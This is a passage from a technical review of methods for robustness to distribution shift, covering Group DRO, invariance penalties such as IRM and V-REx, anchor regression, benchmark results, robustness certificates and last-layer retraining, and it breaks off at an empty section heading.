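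A penalty on differences between domains can protect against domains outside the range of the training data, which Group DRO can't do. Group DRO trains for the noisier of the two hospitals, s = 1.5, and gives X₂ a weight of 0.57. The 2020 paper also describes a minimax version of risk extrapolation that allows negative weights on domains. A weight of 3.5 on the noisier hospital and −2.5 on the other gives 3.5 × 1.5 − 2.5 × 0.5 = 4, so the model trains for a higher noise level than either hospital has. The protection parameter is the lowest weight allowed. When it is zero, the method is Group DRO, and as it falls further below zero, the method approaches strict equality of risks.

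Equal risks are a poor goal if some domains are harder to predict than others. In the earlier example with a constant prediction, suppose the targets in domain B have a noise variance of 200. Group DRO predicts 10, with a risk of 100 in A and 200 in B. V-REx with a very large β moves the prediction to 15, which raises the risk to 225 in both domains. The 2020 paper warns that the method can force equally bad predictions in every domain.

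### Penalising differences in the best classifier

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares classifiers instead of risks. It looks for a featuriser Φ whose features have the same best classifier in every training domain. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the practical version, which minimises the average over domains of

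Rₑ(Φ, b) + λ‖∇_b Rₑ(Φ, b)‖²,

where b is the classifier. The gradient ∇_b Rₑ measures how quickly the risk in domain e would fall if b were adjusted for that domain alone. It is zero when b is already the best classifier there. Setting λ = 0 gives average-risk training, and an infinite λ requires b to be optimal in every domain, provided the risk is convex in b.

In the lab-test example, the best weight on X₂ is 0.80 in the first hospital and 0.57 in the second, so no single classifier using both features is optimal in both. X₁ alone meets the requirement, because its best weight is 1 everywhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that a featuriser that discards everything also meets it. The resulting classifier always predicts zero, which has a risk of 3, so the first term of the objective favours X₁.

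IRM handles differences in noise between environments better than V-REx does. If severity were less predictable in one hospital, the best coefficient on X₁ would still be 1, but the two risks would differ, and V-REx would penalise that difference. However, if only the mix of inputs changes and the model is too simple to fit them all, V-REx can help, while IRM offers no protection.

### Anchor regression and limited shifts

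Anchor regression has the clearest link between a penalty and the changes it protects against. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, start from an anchor A, a variable that affects the others but that they don't affect, such as a label for the hospital. Let r = Y − Xᵀb be the prediction error and r_A the part of it that a linear function of A can predict. With hospital labels, r_A is the average error in each hospital. The method chooses b to minimise

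E[(r − r_A)²] + γE[r_A²].

At γ = 1, the two parts add up to the total squared error, so the method is ordinary least squares. At γ = 0, it ignores differences between the hospitals' average errors. As γ grows without limit, the method approaches instrumental variables regression, which estimates the effect of X on Y using only the variation that A produces. That estimate recovers the causal effect if A influences Y only through X.

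For linear models, Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that the objective equals the largest risk over a set of shifts v added to the variables:

C^γ = {v : vvᵀ ⪯ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ}.

M describes how strongly the anchor moves each variable, and ⪯ means the left side is no larger than the right in any direction. The model is therefore protected against shifts in the directions seen in training, up to √γ times their typical size there. The set excludes shifts in directions the anchor never produced, whatever the value of γ.

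One of their examples has a hidden variable H that affects both X and Y:

X = A + H + noise, Y = X + 2H + noise.

A is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and H and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient is 1, but a larger coefficient predicts better in training because X also carries information about H. Anchor regression gives b = (γ + 4)/(γ + 2). The last four columns show the risk when X shifts by the stated amount.

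| γ | Coefficient | Shifts guarded against | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | none | 3.00 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 19.00 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | up to 1 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.00 | 10.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | up to 2.24 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.35 | 5.33 |
| No limit (instrumental variables) | 1.00 | any size | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Least squares outperforms the causal coefficient until the shift is twice as large as in training. With γ = 5, the model outperforms the causal coefficient up to a shift of about 3.5, well beyond the range it was designed for.

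The causal coefficient also protects only against changes in X. In another example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted the hidden variable instead, and the causal coefficient did worse than both least squares and anchor regression with γ = 5 at every shift size.

Anchor regression also leaves some shifts unpenalised. In the lab-test example, the average error is zero in both hospitals and only the amount of noise differs. The penalty is therefore zero for every predictor, and the method keeps the full weight of 2/3 on X₂ at any finite γ. A developer who expects equipment to become noisier would need a penalty on risks or classifiers instead.

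### A test built to reward invariance

ColoredMNIST is the standard demonstration of these methods. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The shape of a digit gives the right class 75% of the time in every domain. Colour is more reliable in training. A red digit has an 80% chance of belonging to the first class in one training domain and a 90% chance in the other, but only a 10% chance in the test domain.

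Eastwood and colleagues compared methods on this task in 2022, starting either from a randomly initialised network or from one first trained with ERM. The oracle is an ERM model trained on digits without colour.

| Method | Random start | ERM start |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Group DRO | 27.3% | 29.0% |
| IRM | 52.5% | 69.7% |
| V-REx | 55.2% | 71.6% |
| Quantile risk minimisation | 53.4% | 71.4% |
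| Oracle | – | 72.1% |

When training started with ERM, the last three methods came close to the oracle, so they had largely learned to ignore colour. Group DRO failed because colour predicts the label well even in the worse of the two training domains.

The test is about as favourable to invariance as it could be, because its one unstable feature, colour, reverses its relation to the label in the only test domain. A model that used colour alone would be right in 10% of test cases, while one that used shape alone could reach 75%. But if colour were still 85% reliable in the new domain, the colour model would beat the oracle by about 13 points. Colour is the better single feature wherever its reliability is above 75%, and a test with several domains would show how the ranking changes. The result is good evidence that the penalties can remove a misleading feature, but it doesn't show how often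 developers should want to remove an unstable one.

The random start shows a different problem. An untrained network does about equally badly in every domain, so it already satisfies the penalty, and training does little to improve it. Accuracy of 52–55% on a two-class task is barely better than guessing. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports a more extreme case, in which one way of training IRM gave a risk of 0.69 in both training and test domains. If these risks are log losses, a model that gives each class a 50% probability would also score 0.69. The oracle's risks were 0.57 and 0.58, so the IRM model's risk was the same in training and test domains because it had discarded the useful feature as well as the misleading one.

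The penalties have a weaker record on less artificial data. Eastwood and colleagues report average accuracies on DomainBed of 61.6% for IRM and 61.9% for V-REx, compared with 63.3% for ERM. Most of the difference comes from DomainNet, where both methods were about seven points behind ERM. V-REx and ERM were nearly equal on the other four datasets. On the wildlife camera data, IRM's 90% quantile of risk (2.36) was lower than ERM's, but its mean (1.53) and maximum (7.46) were higher.

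### Why a penalty can miss the unstable features

Rosenfeld and colleagues studied whether IRM finds the stable features when it has unlimited data from each domain. In their model, the label has a fixed relation to some features and a relation to others that varies across domains. For linear featurisers, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor if there are more training domains than unstable features. Otherwise its solution relies on unstable features, and a predictor that uses only those features can have a lower training risk than the best invariant one.

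The lab-test example has one unstable feature, so two hospitals are enough. With one hospital, the full predictor is optimal in the only training domain, so IRM does not penalise it. An image model could have hundreds of unstable features and would then need hundreds of domains, far more than any DomainBed dataset has.

Rosenfeld and colleagues proved a worse result for non-linear models. A predictor can almost minimise the penalised objective and behave like the invariant predictor on nearly all the training data, yet match ERM on nearly all inputs from a sufficiently different domain. If the unstable relations reverse in that domain, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero. They extended these results to V-REx and similar methods.

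The proof shows that a poor predictor with a low penalty exists, but not that training will find it, and on ColoredMNIST training found a good one. But the two kinds of predictor behave almost the same on the training domains, so a developer can't tell from a low penalty which one they have.

The usual form of IRM, which restricts the classifier to be linear, has a further weakness. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella et al., 2021) showed that it can miss natural invariances in very simple problems and generalise worse than ERM. The paper also found IRM extremely sensitive to which examples are in the sample. A developer can therefore set a high λ and lose accuracy in ordinary conditions without getting the intended protection.

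### The dispute over causal features

If the penalties are unreliable, an expert could choose the stable features by hand. Causal theory suggests keeping the causes of the label, because the mechanism that produces the label should stay the same when other things change. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

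For each task, they used published research to pick one set of features that almost certainly influence the label and a larger set of arguably causal ones. In the diabetes task, they classed education and former smoking as causal, and obesity as arguably causal because diabetes treatment can also affect weight. High blood pressure was an effect of diabetes, like X₂ in the regression example. They then trained many kinds of model on each set of features and tested them on new domains.

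Models trained on all the features had the best accuracy in both old and new domains in all 16 tasks, up to statistical error. In seven tasks, they also lost less accuracy than the causal models when moved to a new domain, by more than the margin of error. In the five tasks with known effects of the label, adding those effects to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains. IRM and V-REx, which Nastl and Hardt could run on eight tasks, never improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

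This gap is partly due to how few features the strict causal sets contained. The diabetes task had 4 causal features out of 25, and two intensive-care tasks had 5 out of 7,491. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the most common label. But the arguably causal sets were much larger and still never beat the full set. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features per task and found some that clearly beat the full set in only one task. Those subsets all left out the skill that a school exercise tested, even though it is almost certainly a cause of whether a pupil answers correctly.

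*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) replies to Nastl and Hardt by examining how much each feature's relation to the label changed between domains in three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, were among the least stable, while many others hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues attribute this instability to wrong causal labels or to hidden variables that influence both the feature and the outcome. They think the full models did better because they could use stable features that the causal models lacked.

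They also ran a simulation in which the label depends on one causal feature and several others. The full model, which uses all the features, did better than a model using only the causal one when the effect of the others stayed the same, and worse when that effect reversed. If the other features are unrelated to the causal one, the full model stays ahead as long as their effect keeps its sign and more than half its original strength. In the simulation, these features enter the formula for the label just as the causal one does, so it tests stability rather than causality.

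The reply explains the 2024 result without overturning it. Both teams accept that causes are stable only under conditions that these datasets probably don't meet, such as including all the relevant causes. Nastl and Hardt are right that a developer with ordinary tabular data has little reason to delete features just because they aren't causes. But not every feature is safe, as Machlanski and colleagues argue, since one that was stable across the available domains can still change in the next. Whether to keep an unstable feature depends on how far it is likely to change and whether the developer will have data to correct its weight afterwards.

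### Evidence from intensive care

The largest recent test of an invariance penalty gives it modest support. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) used records of about 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases in the United States, Europe and China. They expect some relations in these data to differ between hospitals for medical reasons. Drugs that raise blood pressure should do so everywhere, but the link between those drugs and death depends on which patients a hospital's doctors give them to.

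They tested linear anchor regression and a new version based on decision trees, with the database as the anchor. One task was to predict creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. For the tree-based version, a γ above 1 reduced the squared error by around 1% in four databases and around 3% in a Chinese children's hospital, whose data differed greatly from the training data. In other databases, the penalty gave little or no benefit.

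These percentages are small, but Londschien and colleagues also measured how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model from scratch. For some databases, the best γ roughly doubled that number. In the children's hospital, fewer than 100 patients were enough to match even the penalised model, so that model was of little value there despite a 3% improvement.

The gains also depend on finding a good γ without data from the new hospital. When the team left out one training database at a time and chose the γ with the lowest average error, they usually got a value between 1 and 4, which was too low for the most unusual hospitals. Choosing the γ with the lowest worst-case error instead is difficult because some databases are much harder to predict than others, regardless of the shift.

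Developers also can't set γ from the expected size of the shift alone, as the theory suggests they could. In the linear models, making the ordinary regularisation ten times stronger reduced the best γ by a factor of about ten. Ordinary regularisation already shrinks the model's coefficients, so the same γ can be too large for a strongly regularised model and too small for a weakly regularised one.

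## How the trade-off is measured

Different measures can give different impressions of the same model, as with the 3% improvement in the Chinese children's hospital that was worth so little in local patients. Measures of robustness can give equally different results, because each requires different data and leaves something out.

### Average and worst-domain scores

Researchers most often report each model's average score on the test data and its score in the worst test domain or group. Computing these scores requires labelled data from every test domain but no theory about how the domains differ.

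The worst score depends on how many domains the researcher tests. An extra test domain can lower the worst score but never raise it, so a worst-domain accuracy of 70% over 40 hospitals is a much better result than 70% over four. Having few test examples per domain also exaggerates the differences between domains. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in each of 16 domains, and the test set has 100 examples per domain. The lowest of the 16 measured accuracies will be about 73% on average, just by chance. Retesting the lowest-scoring domain on fresh data would show whether the model really does worse there.

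### Telling a real trade-off from a bad model

A model with lower average accuracy but higher worst-case accuracy than ERM may have lost more average accuracy than the worst-case gain required. In the two-domain example, moving the prediction from c = 1 to c = 7 raises the average risk from 9 to 45 and lowers the largest risk from 81 to 49. Moving it to c = 5 instead is better on both measures, because the average risk and the largest risk are then both 25.

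A model is on the frontier, or Pareto-optimal, if no other available model is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. The trade-off applies only to models on the frontier, since any other model can be replaced by one that is better on one measure and no worse on the other. For average and largest risk, the frontier in the example runs from c = 1 to c = 5.

The choice of measures determines which models are on the frontier. The prediction c = 0 is worse than c = 1 on both average and largest risk, but it is on the frontier if the two measures are risk in A and risk in B, because no prediction has lower risk in A. Föll, Dubatovka and colleagues (2022) use this second kind of frontier in *Gated Domain Units for Multi-source Domain Generalization*. They assume that every domain is a mixture of the same few elementary distributions, and show that the best predictor for such a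 mixture is Pareto-optimal for the risks in those distributions. Pareto-optimality rules out bad models but doesn't determine how much protection to choose.

Their method learns a representation of each elementary distribution and a separate predictor for it, without needing domain labels. For a new input, it combines the predictors, giving more weight to those whose distributions the input resembles. They tested the method on WILDS, a collection of datasets with realistic shifts, against several others, including LISA, which trains on blends of examples, and Fish, which favours updates that help in several domains at once.

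The table covers two of the datasets, CivilComments (the online comments described earlier) and PovertyMap. In PovertyMap, models estimate local wealth from satellite images. The score is the correlation between estimated and actual wealth, and the worst-case score is the lower of the correlations for urban and rural areas.

| Method | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group | PovertyMap, average | PovertyMap, worst case |
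|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.1% | 56.0% | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| ERM ensemble | 92.1% | 55.6% | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Gated domain units (one version) | 92.3% | 56.5% | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| CORAL | 88.7% | 65.6% | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| IRM | 88.8% | 66.3% | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Group DRO | 89.9% | 70.0% | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| LISA | 90.1% | 72.9% | – | – |
| Fish | 89.3% | 75.3% | – | – |

On CivilComments, the best methods trade average accuracy against worst-group accuracy. Moving from gated domain units to LISA lowers average accuracy by 2.2 points and raises worst-group accuracy by 16.4 points. Moving from LISA to Fish lowers average accuracy by another 0.8 points and raises worst-group accuracy by 2.4 points. Group DRO is not part of this trade-off because LISA scores higher on both measures, although LISA's lead in average accuracy is smaller than the variation between runs.

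On PovertyMap, Group DRO was worse than ERM on both measures, so its low average did not reflect a trade-off for better worst-case performance. ERM wasn't on the frontier either, since the ensemble and the gated domain units beat it on both measures. The worst-case score of 0.62 varied by 0.12 between runs, so the size of that gain is uncertain. The ensemble also beat ERM on FMoW, a dataset for classifying land use from satellite images, with average accuracy of 53.6% compared with 52.7% and worst-region accuracy of 34.3% compared with 31.3%. A developer who starts from plain ERM may therefore be able to improve worst-case performance without reducing average performance.

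The loss in average accuracy from protecting against the worst case also depends on the model. With the neural networks used here, Group DRO's average accuracy on CivilComments was 2.2 points below ERM's. With the linear classifiers that Chen and colleagues used, the difference was 12.1 points.

A single poorly chosen setting can make a good method look worse than it is, so a fair comparison requires training each method at several settings of the parameter that controls its worst-case protection, tuning all the methods with equal care, and comparing the resulting curves. Even then, the frontier shows only the best trade-offs found so far, and a better method could remove a trade-off that now looks unavoidable.

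### Quantile curves and DomainBed

A quantile curve plots the α-quantile of a model's risk over the test domains for every α, so it gives more detail than two scores. In the two-domain example, the curve for c = 1 stays at 1 up to α = 0.9 and then jumps to 81, while the curve for c = 5 is flat at 25. The curves cross, so the better choice depends on how many domains the developer wants to protect. If one model's curve were lower everywhere, there would be no trade-off between the two models on this measure.

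The curve requires many test domains. Even with the 48 test cameras of iWildCam, only one or two cameras determined the extreme tail. The curve also does not show which domains a model fails in. Two models can have identical curves even if one fails in the busiest hospitals and the other in hospitals with few patients.

DomainBed can't provide such a curve. Its datasets have three to six domains each, and researchers usually train on all but one, test on the remaining one, and repeat with a different domain left out. Each trained model is therefore tested on only one unseen domain, and the published score is an average over different models.

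Eastwood and colleagues reported averages over five datasets, in which Group DRO was 2.4 points behind ERM. The averages don't show whether Group DRO gained anything in return. Nor do they show whether it was 2.4 points behind on every dataset or 12 points behind on one and level on the rest. The quantile method's average was 0.8 points above ERM's, but this doesn't show how the method performed on the tail of bad domains, where it was designed to improve results.

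Even an accurate score on one unseen domain can be a poor guide to others. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022), in *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains*, trained models on cartoons and sketches from PACS, a dataset of objects in four visual styles. They tested the models on photographs, art and images with added corruption such as blur, and measured each test domain's distance from the training domains in the model's feature space. At one distance, a single method's accuracy ranged from 75% to 90%. Photographs and art were at similar distances, but accuracy on them differed by about 15 points. Testing only on photographs would have overestimated accuracy on other domains at that distance.

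### Worst-case loss at each distance

Another approach is to calculate the largest loss a model could have on any distribution within a given distance of the training data, and to plot that loss against the distance. This requires no test domains. A proven upper limit on the loss is called a certificate.

*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an upper limit on a model's average loss in any population within a chosen Hellinger distance of the training population. For discrete outcomes, the square of this distance, which is an f-divergence, is half the sum of (√p − √q)², where p and q are each outcome's probabilities under the two distributions. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. For a given distance, the limit depends only on the mean and variance of the loss in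 the training population and the largest value the loss can take. It therefore works for any model, but not for a loss without an upper limit, such as squared error on an unrestricted target. The team applied it to large image classifiers trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of object.

For a classifier with error rate R, their limit at distance ρ simplifies to

sin²(arcsin √R + arccos(1 − ρ²)),

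until it reaches 100%. An error rate of 10% on the training population could therefore become 20% at a distance of 0.1, 32% at 0.2 and 46% at 0.3. With a finite sample, the method adds a margin for sampling error.

These figures can be reached. If a domain's share of cases rises from 10% to 20%, as in the two-domain example, the Hellinger distance is about 0.1. A classifier that is always wrong in that domain and always right elsewhere would go from 10% error to 20%, the maximum the formula allows.

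Because the formula depends only on R, a classifier with a lower ordinary error rate has a limit at least as low at every distance. The curves of two classifiers therefore can't cross, and this certificate can't be used to detect a trade-off between ordinary and worst-case error. Hu and colleagues found that f-divergence DRO returned the ordinary classifier for the same reason. With a loss that takes more than two values, models with the same mean loss can have different variances, and their curves can cross.

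Weber and colleagues compared their limits with actual losses in two ways. First, they used a version of the coloured digits in which colour always identifies the class in training and the opposite class in the target domain. When they mixed the two domains in different proportions, the limits were close to the actual error. Second, they generated 100,000 random changes in the class proportions of two datasets. The limits held but were clearly higher than the actual errors. One reason is that random changes may miss the worst one. Another is that the limit covers every kind of shift within the distance, so it is too pessimistic for a developer who expects only the class proportions to change.

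The greatest practical difficulty is estimating the distance to a real target from data, which Weber and colleagues describe as largely an open problem. A developer may therefore know that the error rate is at most 20% within a distance of 0.1 without knowing whether the next hospital is within that distance. If a new scanner's images had nothing in common with the old ones, the distance would be 1, and the certificate would give no useful limit.

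### Training with three radii

Mehra and colleagues use Wasserstein distance instead, so the worst case can include inputs unlike any in the training data. They measure the distance between features in the last layer before the classifier's output, and the adversary can change an example's features but not its label. For a radius ρ, the worst-case loss equals the smallest value, over all γ ≥ 0, of

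γρ² + E[max over z of (ℓ(z, Y) − γ‖z − z₀‖²)],

where z₀ is an example's original feature vector and z is the altered one. The adversary gains from a higher loss but pays a price γ for moving the features. The algorithm alternates between moving the features to raise the loss and adjusting the price so that the average squared movement matches ρ².

Feature spaces have no natural scale, so a distance of 3 in one network may not be comparable to a distance of 3 in another. Each distance is therefore divided by the distance to the closest set of misclassified points. At a normalised distance of 1, there is at least one distribution on which the model misclassifies every point.

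To test how the radius affects the trade-off, they added a DRO loss to existing domain generalisation methods and trained with three radii. In one experiment, they trained on handwritten digits that were upright or rotated by 15° and tested on digits rotated by 30° and 45°. The table shows results for a method that also aligns the training domains' features. The worst-case columns give the largest loss at the same distance as the test domain.

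| Training radius | Accuracy, 30° | Loss, 30° | Worst-case loss, 30° | Accuracy, 45° | Loss, 45° | Worst-case loss, 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DRO | 92.1% | 0.26 | 1.87 | 65.6% | 1.21 | 3.76 |
| 0.5 | 89.6% | 0.38 | 0.85 | 61.1% | 1.24 | 2.02 |
| 1.0 | 88.3% | 0.52 | 0.80 | 54.3% | 1.36 | 1.78 |
| 1.5 | 86.9% | 0.61 | 0.87 | 54.5% | 1.41 | 1.77 |

The smallest radius provided most of the protection. It more than halved the worst-case loss at 30° and reduced accuracy by 2.5 points. Raising the radius from 1.0 to 1.5 increased both the actual and the worst-case loss at 30°, so the model with the largest radius was not on the frontier there. Mehra and colleagues report the same general pattern across datasets, with lower worst-case loss far from the training domains and slightly higher loss on and near them.

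But the actual loss at 45° also rose with the radius. In this experiment, DRO protected against hypothetical distributions and made the model worse on both real unseen domains. This might still be worthwhile for a developer who expects a domain more harmful than rotation, but the experiment doesn't show that one exists. The adversary moves features rather than pixels, so its worst case may not correspond to any possible image.

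The rows are also not fully comparable, because each model has its own feature space. The team observed that corrupted images moved closer to the training data after DRO training, so some of the drop in worst-case loss may come from measuring it at a shorter distance.

On PACS, accuracy didn't fall steadily as the DRO radius grew. With the same feature-aligning method, accuracy on art was 73.2% without DRO, 69.6% at the middle radius of 0.5 and 74.2% at the largest, 0.75. The largest radius also reduced the worst-case loss, from 2.63 without DRO to 1.53. On photographs, it reduced the worst-case loss from 2.14 to 1.27 but lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 89.4%. Testing only the middle radius would have suggested that robustness required a much larger loss of accuracy than it did.

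### Regret and sensitivity

To measure a model's maximum regret over the test domains, a researcher needs enough labelled data from each domain to train a strong reference model for that domain. The measured regret depends on these reference models.

Suppose a model has an error rate of 15% in a new hospital. If a reference model trained on 200 local patients has an error rate of 14%, the estimated regret is 1 point. If another reference trained on 20,000 patients has an error rate of 8%, the estimated regret is 7 points. Low regret can therefore be due to a poor reference, so researchers should report the raw risk as well.

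Worst-case sensitivity can also measure robustness. Gotoh and colleagues calculate the average loss and the sensitivity of the DRO solution at each radius and plot one against the other. The curve is close to the true frontier, and computing it requires only the training data and a choice of uncertainty set.

One example is a shop that has to order stock before it knows the demand, which is usually low but occasionally very high. The example uses a chi-square set, for which sensitivity is proportional to the standard deviation of the cost.

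| Radius | Expected profit | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 211 |
| 0.114 | 10.3 | 190 |
| 1.7 | 3.3 | 186 |

The first step lowers profit by 22% to reduce sensitivity by about 10% (the paper reports 7.7%, which doesn't match its own figures). The second lowers profit by a further 7.0 and reduces sensitivity by only 4. Hardly any shop would want the largest radius, and this is much easier to see from the curve than from the worst-case objective alone.

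The team also showed that changing the system can move the frontier. They added a contract that lets the shop return unsold items for a small payment, with an upfront price equal to the expected payout. At the largest radius, this lowered the sensitivity from 186 to 178 with the same order and expected profit. In medicine, a similar change might be sending doubtful cases to a doctor instead of making the model more conservative.

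Sensitivity describes only small departures from the training distribution, so it may be a poor guide to a large shift. Each kind of sensitivity is also defined by a particular uncertainty set, which gives methods that use that set an advantage in comparisons. In a portfolio problem with 30 industry indices, Gotoh and colleagues compared three uncertainty sets on two kinds of sensitivity. For each kind, the set that defines it produced the most efficient frontier, and the chi-square set, which defines neither, ranked second.

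### When all accuracies rise together

On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on unfamiliar data. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line" because plotting one accuracy against the other puts the models close to a rising line. Föll and colleagues report results that largely fit this pattern on RxRx1, a dataset of microscope images whose domains are batches of laboratory experiments.

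| Method | Accuracy, familiar data | Accuracy, new domains |
|---|---|---|
| LISA | 41.1% | 31.9% |
| ERM | 35.9% | 29.9% |
| ARM-BN | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| CORAL | 34.0% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO | 28.1% | 22.5% |
| IRM | 9.9% | 8.2% |

The methods are in the same order in both columns, except for ARM-BN, which adapts to unlabelled test data. If every model were exactly on such a line, a method that gave up accuracy on familiar data would also lose accuracy on new data, so robust methods could only look worse than ERM.

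Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that this pattern is a sign of an unsuitable benchmark. Robust methods are often meant to stop a model from relying on unstable features. If a shift made those features seriously misleading, the models that relied on them most would do well on familiar data and badly on new data, and the line relating the two accuracies would slope downwards or disappear. A benchmark with a strong upward line therefore doesn't contain the kind of shift that would reveal the benefit of robust methods. They found the pattern in most of the widely used benchmarks they examined.

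The lab-test example shows how the size of a shift can reverse the ranking of models. The table compares three models that give the test different weights. Each is evaluated in the training hospital and in two new hospitals, where the test's noise variance is 1.25 times and 13 times its value in the training hospital.

| Weight on the lab test | Risk in training | Risk at 1.25 times the noise | Risk at 13 times the noise |
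|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 6.00 |
| 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 2.33 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The full weight would always score best on a benchmark made up of hospitals like the first new one, so that benchmark couldn't show that a smaller weight is safer in hospitals like the second.

Existing benchmarks are a reasonable guide to common shifts if their test domains are representative of those where people will use the model. But researchers often choose domains because data are available, so an upward line in a benchmark is weak evidence that harmful shifts are rare in practice. If laboratories, cameras and hospitals do rarely differ enough to reverse a ranking, ERM's success is useful information, and a benchmark built around reversals would exaggerate the need for protection.

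Salaudeen and colleagues are therefore right that these benchmarks are poor tests of whether a method can protect against misleading features. But the benchmarks can still help measure how much performance is lost when that protection is unnecessary. A developer needs both kinds of test and an estimate of how often each kind of shift will occur.

An upward line can also hide a trade-off between the best models, because a few very poor ones can create most of the correlation. IRM's accuracy of about 10% on RxRx1 strongly affects the slope but is irrelevant to anyone choosing between good models. ERM and ARM-BN each beat the other by about one point on one measure, which looks like a small trade-off, but LISA beats both models on both measures.

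### Pretrained vision-language models

Pretraining on huge collections of captioned web images makes it harder to tell which domains are unseen. Even if a model's DomainBed training data contains no sketches, the model may have learned from millions of them during pretraining. A high score on sketches may then reflect the pretraining rather than the method under test.

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) divided the DomainBed test images by how well a pretrained model already matched each image to the text of its label. Recent methods did very well on the well-matched images, but every method they evaluated struggled on the rest. The gap between easy and hard images therefore persists with pretrained models, even though average scores have risen. This result doesn't show how much average accuracy a pretrained model would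 lose under a worst-case method.

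## What conservative models lose when they must adapt

The scores discussed so far describe a model that stays fixed after deployment, but developers often keep updating a model, either with labelled data from the new domain or through test-time adaptation, which *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) surveys. A conservative model may be at a disadvantage here because its featuriser may no longer compute the features that would help in the new domain, and its predictions may be too close to 50% for it to learn much from them.

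### Missing features and ignored features

Refitting the classifier can restore a feature that the classifier did not use, but not one that the featuriser has dropped. In the lab-test example, the fully conservative model has a risk of 2. Suppose a new hospital's test is as reliable as the training average, so that the lowest attainable risk is 0.67. If the featuriser still passes on the test result and the variables are normally distributed, refitting on 20 labelled patients lowers the expected risk to about 0.75. If the featuriser has dropped the test result, the risk stays at 2 however many patients the hospital labels.

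The difference in the amount of labelled data needed is much larger for a neural network. In a ResNet50 with two classes, the last layer has about 4,000 of the network's roughly 23 million parameters, so a few hundred labelled examples can be enough to refit that layer.

Training methods differ in which part of the model they are likely to affect. Group DRO changes how much each group's errors count, while an invariance penalty such as IRM's directly favours featurisers that leave out unstable features. *DivIL* (2025) argues that strong penalties also narrow the range of stable features a model uses. A developer with some labelled data from the new domain can retrain the last layer to check whether the model has learned the features it needs there. If accuracy recovers, the model already had them; otherwise, they are missing or in a form that a linear layer can't use.

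### Retraining the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) turned this into a method called deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains the last layer of an ERM network on held-out data with balanced groups. Jo and colleagues compared this method with Group DRO.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) applied this step to networks trained with ERM and Group DRO, which then performed similarly. Most of Group DRO's advantage therefore came from better weights in the last layer rather than better features. In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) similarly argue that ERM may already learn good enough features for new domains, and that retraining the last layer on a little target data would give excellent performance.

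This is encouraging for anyone who has to adapt a Group DRO model, but on Waterbirds, retraining on balanced groups tests only whether the network still represents the bird, not the background. A developer would want the background feature back if backgrounds were informative in the new domain.

ERM features aren't always good enough either. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) found that the hidden layers of ERM networks depend heavily on the misleading attribute, and that this dependence is associated with worst-group error. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data. It could improve performance on the worst group, but the retrained models were still susceptible to misleading features.

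The held-out data matter as much as the features. Earlier work found that retraining the last layer helped the worst group even when the held-out data were an unbalanced part of the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that neural collapse explained this. In neural collapse, the features of all training examples in a class converge towards a single point. They found no sign of it within the usual length of training on four datasets.

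Group balance was a better explanation. Retraining on held-out data with the same group balance as the training data gave no improvement over ERM, but retraining on better-balanced data gave a large improvement. A popular variant that needs no group labels gives more weight to held-out examples that the original model gets wrong, and Hill and colleagues show that this works mainly because it balances the groups indirectly. If a hospital refits the last layer on whatever patients come in, the new weights will therefore probably favour its most common kind of patient.

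### Why flat predictions teach slowly

Without labels, a model has to learn from its own predictions. One common way is to treat the predictions as labels, called pseudo-labels. Another is entropy minimisation, which adjusts the model to make its predictions more confident.

Both work poorly when predictions are flat, as they can be after training with a large uncertainty set. In a two-class model that gives the likelier class a probability p, entropy minimisation raises that class's log-odds z with a gradient of size z × p(1 − p). This is about 0.20 at p = 90%, 0.10 at 60%, 0.05 at 55% and zero at 50%. Many methods also skip predictions below a confidence threshold. If the threshold is 80%, a model whose confidence never exceeds 60% won't adapt at all.

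A wrong prediction does less damage when signals are weak, but a flat model learns slowly even in domains where most of its predictions are right.

### Stable feature boosting

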